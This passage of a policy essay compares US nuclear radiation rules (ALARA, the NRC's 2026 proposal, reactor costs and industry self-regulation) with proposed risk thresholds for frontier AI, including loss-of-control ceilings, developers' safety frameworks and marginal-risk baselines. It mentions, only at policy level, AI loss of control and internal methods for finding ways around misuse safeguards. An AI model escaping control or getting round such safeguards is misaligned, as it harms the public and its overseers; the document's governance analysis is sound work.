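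Idaho National Laboratory, the US government's main nuclear research site, attacked ALARA on different grounds in July 2025. Its *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards for Workers and the Public Based on Current Scientific Evidence* argues that studies have not reliably shown harm from doses below about 10 rem. It recommended keeping the 5 rem limit for workers, dropping ALARA below that limit, and raising the limit for the public from 0.1 rem a year to 0.5. If doses in this range do no harm, money spent on reducing them is wasted, however carefully the operator weighs the costs. The argument depends on this reading of the science, and the NRC reviewed much the same evidence a year later and found no threshold that it could defend.

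Britain also reviewed its nuclear regulation that year, through a government taskforce led by John Fingleton, an economist and former head of the competition authority. Its *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* concluded that Britain had become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The review attributed this to overlapping regulators and a culture that rewarded caution, and its 47 recommendations included a more proportionate use of ALARP where risks are already low. The government accepted the recommendations in principle within days. The government, the industry and the regulators have agreed on joint principles for applying ALARP, which leave the legal duty unchanged.

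### Does the rule work the way its critics think?

The American rule already tells operators to take cost into account, and the NRC defended it on that ground in 2021. A test based on a price per person-rem also breaks the link between a plant's savings and its required spending on protection, on which Devanney's argument depends. Suppose a better turbine saves a plant $20 million a year. A shield that costs $10,000 for each person-rem averted still fails at the NRC's value of $5,200, because the savings on the turbine don't enter the calculation. The shield would pass only if it became cheaper, and then it would be worth buying.

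Devanney's mechanism therefore works only if people read "reasonable" as "affordable". The NRC found that plants use widely varying prices, mostly far above its own. This is evidence that many plants stopped following the official price, but not that the prices they used followed the cost of coal.

This suggests that the NRC could have written a price into the rule. It did so in 1975 for the equipment that filters reactor emissions, but then failed to update the figure for fifty years. The agency says it considered clarifying that ALARA requires only reasonable measures, but rejected the idea because it would not settle the matter for good. That may be true of a clarification in words, but a binding price that adjusts automatically for inflation would leave much less to argue about.

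### What happened to doses

The NRC's yearly exposure reports show that workers at an average American reactor received a combined dose of about 790 person-rem in 1980. By the mid-1990s the figure was about 200, and in 2010 it was just over 80. The combined dose fell by about 90 percent while reactors produced more electricity. If operators had feared a ratchet as much as the manager in Weitzman's model, they would have held back easy improvements, and they evidently didn't on any large scale. Even in its proposal to abolish ALARA, the NRC accepts that the principle has generally led to low doses.

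It is harder to say how much of the fall ALARA caused. The starting point was unusually high because the changes the NRC ordered after Three Mile Island sent many workers into radioactive parts of existing plants. Operators later improved the chemistry of the cooling water and replaced parts containing cobalt, which becomes strongly radioactive inside a reactor. They also shortened refuelling shutdowns, mainly to sell more electricity, which reduced the hours people spent near the reactor.

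Until the 1991 revision of the rules came fully into force in 1994, the general regulation said only that licensees *should* make every reasonable effort to reduce doses. The revision made this a requirement, but most of the fall in doses since 1980 had already happened by then. Neither defenders nor critics of ALARA can therefore attribute that part of the fall, or what operators spent on it, to the binding duty. The earlier wording probably had some effect, because inspectors and individual licence conditions did put some pressure on operators before 1994.

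Falling doses also don't show that the money was well spent. At $5,200 per person-rem, the reduction from 790 to 80 person-rem is worth about $3.7 million a year for each reactor, which would justify a good deal of shielding and planning. Halving the dose from 80 to 40 would be worth only about $208,000 a year, so the critics' case is much stronger now than it was in 1980. A plant that still has the staff and habits it developed when large reductions were possible may well be spending more than the remaining reductions are worth.

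### What happened to construction costs

Critics of nuclear regulation have good reason to say that it raised the cost of American reactors. The physicist Bernard Cohen estimated in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that tightening regulation had quadrupled the real cost of a plant between the early 1970s and the early 1980s. But much of that regulation dealt with accidents. The NRC wrote new fire protection rules after a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in 1975 and ordered many other changes after Three Mile Island. ALARA, by contrast, applies to the doses people receive in normal operation, and in 1983 the NRC dropped the idea of applying it to accident risks.

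*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) attributes more than half of the increase in American construction costs between 1976 and 1987 to "soft" costs such as supervising workers, rather than to the reactor's hardware. The cost of the containment building more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety regulation explained only part of that increase. In recent projects, workers got far less done per hour than the industry had expected.

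Regulation may cause some of the soft costs as well. If a crew waits two days for an inspector or rebuilds a wall after a rule changes, the accounts record the expense as labour and supervision. This is a reason to attribute some of the soft costs to regulation in general, but it doesn't single out ALARA.

Comparing countries is a better test, because nearly all have adopted some version of ALARA. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) covers 349 reactors in seven countries. American costs rose steeply from the late 1960s, while French costs rose much less and South Korean costs fell. The South Korean industry supplied its own figures, and outsiders have not audited them. Still, if the duty to reduce doses were enough to make reactors unaffordable, it should have done so in South Korea too.

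The EPR, a large reactor of French and German design, has been built under several regulators. EDF, the French company building two of them at Hinkley Point in England, explains its overspending there by saying that British rules required about 7,000 design changes, which added 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete. The EPRs in Finland and France had no British regulator and still cost more than three times their original budgets, while those in China were much cheaper. British requirements probably added to the cost of Hinkley Point, but they can't be the main reason that EPRs are so expensive to build in Europe.

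### What has changed in the United States

In Executive Order 14300, signed on 23 May 2025, President Trump told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the linear no-threshold model. According to the NRC, proposed rules are due by 23 February 2026 and final rules by 23 November 2026.

The Department of Energy moved faster. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), it removed ALARA from its own radiation rules in January 2026 without adopting a direct replacement. Law360's *Radiation Standard Shift Might Add Complications For Cos* points out that the department's authority is mostly limited to its own employees, contractors and federal sites. The NRC, or states that apply compatible rules, regulate commercial power plants, hospitals and most other users of radioactive material.

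The NRC announced its proposal on 1 July and published it on 15 July. It would keep the yearly limits of 5 rem for workers and 0.1 rem for the public. It would also keep the linear model as the basis for its standards, because it found no better one that was ready to use. But it would delete ALARA from its regulations and replace it with a "graded approach to dose management", in which an employer has to do more as the expected dose rises. For workers, the NRC gives these examples:

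| Expected dose in a year | What the employer must do |
|---|---|
| Above 0.1 rem | Give the worker radiation training |
| Above 0.5 rem | Measure the worker's individual dose |
| Above 5 rem | Use a special procedure for exceeding the yearly limit |

The first two requirements already exist. They are meant to keep workers within the limit, and neither requires anyone to reduce a dose. The NRC plans guidance that would keep the cost test as one acceptable method, letting an employer reject a measure that costs more than $5,200 per person-rem. An operator would not need to analyse doses to members of the public that are expected to be below 0.025 rem a year.

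The NRC's proposal would keep its numerical radiation dose limits but make them easier to exceed. Workers could go above 5 rem in one year if their total over several years stayed within a separate limit. Operators could also ask for higher limits for the public in particular cases. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said in the agency's announcement that "our radiation dose limits remain unchanged", and NRC (2026) calls the change a gain in clarity. In KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power*, Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which often criticizes the industry, warns that parts of the proposal could raise permitted doses.

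He singles out the constraint on emissions, which would rise from 0.01 to 0.025 rem a year. The NRC calculates that 70 years of exposure at the present constraint would add 350 in a million to a person's risk of fatal cancer, and that exposure at the new one would add about 875 in a million. It compares these figures with the roughly 200,000 in a million who die of cancer anyway. Both are small by that comparison but high by EPA's usual ceiling for industrial air pollution, which is about 100 in a million. Few people would receive anything like these doses if plants went on emitting as little as they do now.

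The new constraint would change an operator's reasons for keeping emissions low. A plant below 0.025 rem would only have to keep yearly records. At or above that level, it would have to send reports to the NRC and consider cost-effective repairs, and if there were none, it could propose a higher constraint for itself. A plant at 0.03 rem would therefore have a good reason to cut its emissions slightly, but one at 0.02 rem would have no regulatory reason to cut them to 0.002 rem, even if it could do so cheaply.

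### Would doses rise?

The NRC expects them to stay well below the limits. Work in a highly radioactive area is slow and expensive because the employer has to restrict access and carry out more surveys, so the owner has a reason to reduce doses whatever the rules require. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, told reporters that plants would not "let everything run up to the limits".

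ALARA would also take time to disappear from practice. The National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026) notes that it may be written into a company's procedures, licence conditions and contracts, and into state law. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) says that existing programmes would already satisfy the new rule and companies could keep them. Nieh expects little change at existing large reactors. He thinks the main benefit will go to companies designing smaller ones, which would know from the start what they had to provide.

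These are good reasons to think that doses at large reactors won't jump, but they are weaker for a new design. A reactor's designer decides how thick the walls are and how much room a worker has to reach a valve, and the owner can't easily change either afterwards. If designers use the new freedom to save concrete, the higher doses will appear years later, when operators have fewer ways to reduce them.

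### What the $9.53 million covers

The NRC estimates that its proposal would save the industry about $9.53 million a year, state regulators $244,000 and the NRC itself about $704,000. These figures use a 7 percent discount rate and cover the whole package, which includes the end of ALARA, simpler reporting, newer methods of calculating doses and easier approval of breathing equipment. The NRC's summary has no separate figure for ALARA.

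The saving is tiny for an industry of this size. Even if all of it went to the country's 94 or so power reactors, each would save about $100,000 a year. That is about one cent per megawatt-hour, compared with a generating cost of roughly $30. If ALARA had been holding back nuclear power as Devanney describes, removing it should save far more.

The estimate may well be too low. The NRC states that it could not quantify everything, including precise savings and benefits. Savings at existing plants are also voluntary, since nobody has to change a programme that already complies. The walls of those plants were paid for decades ago, whereas a new design with less shielding might save much more. Nieh expects the gain to come from new designs, but the summary has no figure for those savings.

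The headline figures also leave out the cost of any extra radiation that workers or neighbours receive. At the NRC's price of $5,200 per person-rem, an increase of about 1,800 person-rem a year would cancel the industry's saving. That is roughly a fifth of the 8,600 or so person-rem that workers at all American reactors together received in 2010. The NRC does not expect such an increase, but its case for a net benefit depends on being right about that.

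In September, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published a letter asking Nieh to justify each change the NRC was making under the order and expressing particular concern about the radiation proposal. The agency had already turned down Senator Patty Murray's request for more time to comment, and Nieh (2026) told her that 45 days were sufficient.

The NRC missed the November deadline for this rule, and no final version appears to have come out by 1 December 2026. An earlier NRC schedule gave 23 November as the publication date. In July, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which follows the agency's timetable, listed 31 December, and by September the date had moved to 17 February 2027. Nieh told Reuters in September that the wider overhaul would continue "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

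The final radiation rule could differ from the proposal. On 3 November, the NRC published another final rule under the same order, on licensing hearings. The agency had dropped two of its original ideas for that rule, including limits on who may represent people without a lawyer, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Until the radiation rule is final, ALARA remains a legal requirement for the NRC's licensees.

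### What an owner stands to lose

An invented example shows how far regulators can rely on an owner's self-interest, as Chauncey Starr proposed in 1981. Suppose a reactor is worth $5 billion to its owner and has a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 years. The expected loss is

$5 billion ÷ 10,000 = $500,000 a year

The owner should therefore be willing to pay up to $250,000 a year for equipment that halves the chance of core damage. Suppose one core melt in ten leads to a large release that does $100 billion of damage outside the plant. The expected damage from these releases is $1 million a year, twice the owner's expected loss. Better containment could halve that damage, saving the public $500,000 a year, but it would not preserve the reactor's value, because the core would already have melted. Starr left decisions about this kind of equipment to the NRC.

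Three Mile Island showed how much an accident can cost a plant's owner. The damaged reactor had been in commercial service for three months. Cleanup cost about $1 billion, and the owner had only $300 million of property insurance. The undamaged reactor at the same site stayed shut for more than six years.

There is also some evidence that owners respond to this kind of incentive. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that earned money only when the plants ran. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014), Catherine Hausman compared the plants that were sold with those that were not. Safety did not get worse after the sales, despite fears that the new owners would neglect it to save money, and on some measures it improved. A reactor that shuts down unexpectedly earns nothing, so the owners had a reason to prevent the faults that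 cause shutdowns.

That reason applies only to problems that soon interrupt production. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, the NRC wanted the reactor's lid inspected by the end of 2001 because cracks had turned up at similar plants. The owner persuaded it to wait until a refuelling shutdown in February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the lid's thick steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The plant was closed for two years, at a cost of about $600 million. The owner had a strong financial reason to avoid this outcome, but the cost of an early shutdown was much clearer to its managers than the damage to the lid.

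### Insurers and other operators

American law limits how much a reactor owner can lose through claims from the public. Each site carries $500 million of private liability insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, or roughly $16 billion in total. The Fukushima accident has cost Japan well over $100 billion. An American owner therefore has little financial reason to care whether a very bad accident does $20 billion of damage or $200 billion.

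But the same arrangement gives every owner a stake in the safety of other owners' plants. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant. An accident anywhere could also turn the public against all reactors or lead the NRC to shut plants of the same design.

The utilities had learned this from Three Mile Island. Within nine months of the accident they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect and grade each plant. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how INPO works. INPO reported the grades at a private meeting of the companies' chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew about it. The utilities also created their own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which considered INPO's grades when setting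 premiums.

This arrangement largely avoids the ratchet effect. A plant that improves raises the industry average slightly, but it gains in rank and may pay less for insurance, while a plant that holds back falls behind. Automatic shutdowns fell from an average of about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO tracked that figure, along with workers' combined radiation dose. Its comparisons probably explain some of the fall in doses, and perhaps some of the spending, that people attribute to ALARA.

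Peer pressure did not always work by itself. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little result. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then wrote a scathing letter to the company's directors, and its top executives soon left. Rees concluded that INPO's influence depended on the NRC's power to close a plant. INPO also keeps its grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether they are too generous.

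Reactor operators will still have reasons to reduce doses if the NRC abolishes ALARA, because of INPO, their insurer and the cost of labour in radioactive areas. An industrial radiography firm, which sends workers to check welds with a portable radioactive source, doesn't belong to INPO and has no billion-dollar plant to lose. Its workers receive some of the doses closest to the limit, and they would lose more of their protection than reactor workers, who have been the focus of most of the debate.

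## What targets have been proposed or adopted for AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems also use thresholds, but nearly all of these describe what a system can do rather than how often an accident may occur, which a nuclear regulator can specify as a yearly frequency of core damage. An AI company names an ability, such as helping someone with a science degree make a biological weapon, and promises stronger safeguards once a model has it.

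The firmest numerical thresholds in AI law are for the computing power used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶. Koessler and colleagues propose using such thresholds only to select models for closer study, because training compute is easy to measure but a very poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

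California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The definition specifies how large the accident must be but not how often one may happen, so a developer can't tell from it whether a one-in-1,000 chance is acceptable.

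### Ceilings on the risk of catastrophe

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has asked AI companies for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of their systems to one in 100 million. He made the request in December 2025, when commenting on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, and compared it with the requirements for nuclear reactors.

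The comparison is loose, because the American benchmark for core damage allows a frequency 10,000 times higher than Russell's figure, and even the Japanese and South Korean objective for large releases allows one 100 times higher. Russell's figure matches the design target that Chauncey Starr proposed in 1981 for the risk to a reactor's neighbour. At that rate, if losing control of an AI system killed everybody, each person's yearly chance of dying that way would be one in 100 million, and the expected toll among 8 billion people would be about 80 deaths a year.

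Other inherited standards give very different ceilings. If the NRC's objective for prompt death applied to each person on Earth, it would allow extinction once in 2 million years. The Dutch formula for group risk, 0.001/n², would allow it once in about 64 billion trillion years. Nobody designed either rule for extinction, and they differ because they give different extra weight to many people dying at once. Even for an accident that kills 1,000 people, the regulators' thresholds that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in 100 billion per year.

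The *Guardian* reported in May 2025 that Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wanted companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system. He has not set a maximum acceptable value for this probability, which he calls the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton, a physicist who is said to have approved the first atomic test after learning that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was slightly less than one in three million.

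That figure seems to be a slip. The story comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who gave Compton's cut-off as about three in a million, nine times as high. Hans Bethe, who led the bomb project's theorists, later wrote that the reaction was impossible and had never been a matter of probabilities. The Compton story is therefore a poor precedent for any particular number, but Tegmark's request for a calculation doesn't depend on it.

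### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a way to link probabilities of harm to the abilities that developers already test for. A company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm it will accept. It then models the steps by which an AI system could lead to that harm, and sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed the risk threshold.

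Suppose a regulator will accept a rise of one in 10,000 in the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose also that analysts believe 40 groups a year try to mount such an attack, each with a one-in-200,000 chance of success without AI.

chance without AI: 40 × 1/200,000 = 1 in 5,000 a year

allowed rise for each group: 1/10,000 ÷ 40 = 1 in 400,000

The allowed rise is half of each group's original chance, so a model available to all of them would reach the capability threshold once it made success 1.5 times as likely. If safeguards stopped nine groups in ten from getting any help, the model could make success six times as likely for the rest before the total rise exceeded one in 10,000. The capability threshold therefore depends on the safeguards and the number of groups as well as the accepted risk. The figure of 40 groups is a guess, and doubling it would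 halve the allowed rise for each group.

Writing the risk down first helps a company treat different dangers consistently. A company that sets separate thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons, without estimating either risk, may be far stricter about one than the other. Having the risk in writing also makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a result, that the result was acceptable all along. But it gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no one assessor controls the overall estimate.

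They recommend using risk thresholds to inform decisions but not to determine them, because estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. They don't propose a number. They note that regulators in other industries have mostly copied one another's figures or looked at the risks people accept in daily life. They think AI may need a proper cost-benefit analysis, since its benefits may not resemble those of any other industry.

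*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, starts from outcomes that nobody should tolerate. These include attacks with weapons of mass destruction, but also large-scale discrimination and economic disruption, which may build up from many systems without any single disaster. It recommends that developers compare a model with a suitable base case, the world without that model, decide whether the model increases the risk minimally or substantially, and leave a margin of safety for error. It gives no standard scale of severity or definitive likelihoods, and the assessment depends heavily on who decides what counts as "substantial".

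### What experts preferred

For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked 379 experts in late 2024 to rate their agreement with 98 statements from −2 (strong disagreement) to 2 (strong agreement). Of those experts, 166 took part.

| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Conflicts of interest can affect how thresholds are set | 1.54 |
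| Thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers | 0.62 |
| Risk thresholds should draw on those of other industries | 0.61 |
| Risk thresholds should rest on costs and benefits | 0.59 |
| Risk thresholds should reflect risks people accept in daily life | −0.02 |
| Exceeding a risk threshold should automatically block release | 0.00 |

The experts did not support basing thresholds on everyday risk, as the NRC's safety goals do. They mildly favoured borrowing thresholds from other industries, but agreed more strongly (0.82) that those thresholds might not apply to AI. Nearly a third were neutral on whether thresholds should be numerical.

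Survey respondents from the private sector were slightly against basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (−0.08), while all other respondents were in favour (0.70). Koessler and colleagues recommend this step, and Schuett is an author of both their paper and the survey. The survey had no question on whether thresholds are a good idea, so its results are better evidence of which kinds experts prefer than of how much they want thresholds.

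### The European code

The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but a company can use the code to show that it complies with the AI Act, much as an aircraft manufacturer can use the FAA's guidance to show that it complies with FAA regulations. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed.

The code requires a company to have acceptance criteria for each systemic risk it identifies. Every company must include four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the company defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add estimates of risk. At least one tier must describe abilities the model does not yet have. The company must explain why its tiers keep the risk acceptable and leave a safety margin. If the risk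 is unacceptable, the company may not simply go ahead with development or sale.

The code does not specify a probability. One company could accept a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe and another a one-in-a-million chance, and both could comply if the Commission's AI Office accepted their reasoning. The Commission has been able to fine developers under the Act since August 2026, so the criteria a company proposes for itself can have legal force and, in effect, work like a limit.

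### What the developers' own frameworks contain

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to such harm easier, and one with "Critical" capability could open new ones. For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches High if it gives a novice meaningfully more help than the tools available in 2021. The thresholds do not include a probability of severe harm.

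The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". A model reaches the level for weapons if its help to people with low or medium resources would result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. Expected harm is the probability of harm multiplied by its size, so the definition depends on a probability, which Google DeepMind doesn't give.

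Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has the most detailed thresholds of the three. One threshold covers weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Another threshold concerns AI that automates AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. The baseline for the doubling is the fastest sustained progress that Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. If more computing power and better methods would normally produce a ninefold gain in a year, doubling the pace would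 produce two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain.

These numbers are specific enough for other people to argue about whether a model has reached them, but they describe the model and the pace of research, and none is a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, states its main claims in words, for example that severe hidden misalignment is "very unlikely" and that expected harm from known misalignment is "low". One reader may take "very unlikely" to mean a 1 in 20 chance, while another may take it to mean 1 in 10,000.

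Anthropic has also set itself a safety goal based on a level of performance already achieved. In February 2026 it undertook to build, by 1 January 2027, an internal method of finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to do at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders in its bug bounty programme, which pays people who find such weaknesses. Anthropic was only moderately confident of meeting the deadline. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic met the goal on 6 October and removed it from its list of goals. The target is useful because outsiders could in principle check the comparison. But it compares two ways of finding weaknesses, and a method that beats the bounty hunters could still miss a weakness that a hostile government would find.

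| Source | Number for harm or ability | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Loss of control at most once in 100 million years | Nuclear reactors, loosely |
| Tegmark | None; asks companies to calculate one | None |
| Koessler and colleagues | None | Left open; favour costs and benefits |
| Raman and colleagues | No definitive likelihood | The world without the model |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | None |
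| EU code | None | Tiers chosen by the developer |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | For weapons, the tools of 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | None | Harm without the model's help |
| Anthropic | Five times the cost of its researchers; double the pace of progress | Its own staff; progress without AI; for novel weapons, the AI of 2023 |

### Marginal risk and its moving baseline

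Several of these targets cover only marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could do without it. If a student can find a dangerous recipe in a library, a model that repeats it adds little risk. Koessler and colleagues think this is usually the right measure for dangers that existed before AI, such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, since a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5 percent rise in deaths from sharks.

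They also point out that nobody has settled what "anyway" includes. It could mean a world without AI, a world with all of today's models, or a world with today's models except the developer's own.

Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack was 10 in a million in 2023. A rule allows each new model to add at most 2 in a million to the risk from everything already on the market. Several companies take turns releasing models, and each model adds 1.8 in a million.

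| Release | Yearly chance of an attack, in a million | Added by this release | Added since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 11.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2nd | 13.6 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 5th | 19.0 | 1.8 | 9.0 |
| 6th | 20.8 | 1.8 | 10.8 |
| 10th | 28.0 | 1.8 | 18.0 |
| 20th | 46.0 | 1.8 | 36.0 |

Every release passes, but by the twentieth the risk is more than four times what it was at the start. Five companies that each release a model every six months would reach twenty releases in two years. Each company could truthfully report that it had added almost no risk. If one of them withdrew its latest model, the risk would hardly fall, because attackers could switch to a rival's.

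A rule that allowed a total rise of 10 in a million since 2023 would stop the sixth release. OpenAI's comparison with 2021 and Anthropic's with 2023 work this way, so a model can't pass just because it is only slightly more dangerous than the last one. But defences may improve after the baseline date, so that an ability that was dangerous in 2023 matters less later. A fixed baseline also doesn't determine how several companies should share the permitted total. If each of the five may add 10 in a million, the risk could rise by 50 in a million. Aviation regulators gave each failure condition a share of one total, but no AI regulator has divided a total among developers.

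The European code has a partial safeguard. It lets a developer do less testing on a model that is as safe as an earlier "safe reference model", but only if the new model's scores on relevant benchmarks are at most negligibly higher than the earlier model's. A series of steadily more capable models would therefore not qualify.

Including models that competitors are expected to release loosens the baseline further. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company could then behave recklessly, partly because it expected the others to. In the example, a company whose model added a risk of 5 in a million could argue that rivals were about to add 4 in a million anyway, leaving a marginal risk of 1 in a million.

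### A target that depends on competitors

Anthropic's first policy, published in 2023, required the company to pause training if its models' abilities outran its safety measures (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*). Anthropic removed this commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, effective 24 February 2026.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For the most dangerous abilities, its recommendations for the industry include security strong enough to keep well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic promises to follow those recommendations itself only where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing so. Semafor reported in February that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over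 a competitor.

Under its old policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others did. Part of the new policy uses other companies' conduct as the baseline. Anthropic argues that the public bears the combined risk from all developers, and that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

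The argument is stronger for some risks than for others. Suppose two companies each offer a model that would help a terrorist equally well. If one withdraws its model, the terrorist uses the other, and the risk stays about the same. But suppose each company also has a one-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing control of its own system. If one pauses and the other continues, the total risk falls from about two in 1,000 to one in 1,000, unless the pause makes the other company more reckless. A reactor's owner is in this second position, and a regulator would not let one plant exceed its limit because another had.

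GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic did not lower any of its existing protections. Anthropic also promised to match a competitor's protections if they were more effective and cost about the same. Unlike the conditions on pausing, which can only loosen the target, that promise can make it stricter. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it announces the change publicly and the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. Google DeepMind notes that its safeguards benefit society less if other developers don't adopt similar ones.

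Critics mostly object that Anthropic gave up a fixed commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the company now relies on arguments that it finds reasonable itself, though he thinks dropping a commitment openly is more honest than breaking it quietly. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one participant maintained that the earlier policy had read as unconditional and that staff had never described it as depending on other companies. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode made the change one of his main complaints about the company. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* recounts that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of costly steps the company had taken anyway, including delaying one model.

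Anthropic has since delayed another model. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company moved the start of training from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and safeguards. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The delay shows that the new policy doesn't prevent Anthropic from slowing down alone. But it would fit within a lead of a few months, so it doesn't show whether the company would wait a year if safety required it.

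### Who should choose the number

*Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, reports that government agencies usually define acceptable risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicine, and companies have to show that they meet it, while AI developers mostly do both. Respondents to the expert survey showed little support for that arrangement. The statement that companies alone should set thresholds scored −1.43, the lowest of all 98 statements. Having governments alone set them scored −0.42, and having panels that also include academics, civil society and affected people do so scored 1.08.

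Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, make the strongest case against the developers. They draw on Starr, who held that in a democracy technical experts should measure the risk and society should decide how much to accept. They argue that AI companies and the safety organisations around them have taken over that decision, justifying looser standards by citing a race with China and speculative extinction risks, and using terms such as "safety case" in weaker senses than engineers do. Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military systems and critical infrastructure, where they want AI to meet existing thresholds. They reject average human performance as a standard for such systems because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do.

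This argument is hard to rebut when the AI has a defined use. If a company puts a language model into an aircraft's flight controls, a failure that destroys the aircraft is no more acceptable than one caused by conventional software. The company should have to meet the existing limit of one such failure per billion flight hours or keep the model out of the controls.

It works less well for a general-purpose model, which has no single function whose failures anyone could count. Developers inherited no limit on how much a chatbot may increase the chance of a biological attack, so they could not have weakened one. They released models before any public body had chosen an acceptable level of risk, and they accepted some level of risk each time. Koessler and colleagues argue that companies were already making these choices implicitly. A published threshold at least lets outsiders see part of the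 choice and object to it. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, agree that emerging AI practice often departs from established risk management and may undermine it. They attribute some of the difficulty to a lack of scientific consensus in a fast-changing field.

The nuclear precedent was also less democratic than Khlaaf and Myers West suggest, because Starr and others in the industry proposed their own numbers. But a public regulator then took comments and adopted its own figures. This is a good reason to let AI developers propose thresholds but leave the final decision to someone else.

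Anthropic now accepts much of this. It writes in its policy that third parties, perhaps through national regulation, should decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is adequate. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation. Under these principles, as Mathur describes them, government agencies or licensed testers would examine new models, and regulators could block a release, or even training and use inside the company, if they judged the risk unacceptable. Regulators would then have to define "unacceptable", as the NRC had to define "adequate protection".

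## Setting and testing a target for AI development

A regulator who wants to forbid "unacceptable" risk from AI must first decide how to measure that risk. The main options are harm per year, per model, per training run and per task.

### Harm per what?

The public has most reason to care about harm per year, and Stuart Russell's ceiling of one in 100 million is also set per year. But the yearly total depends on every developer and user, so no single company controls it or can show that it is low enough.

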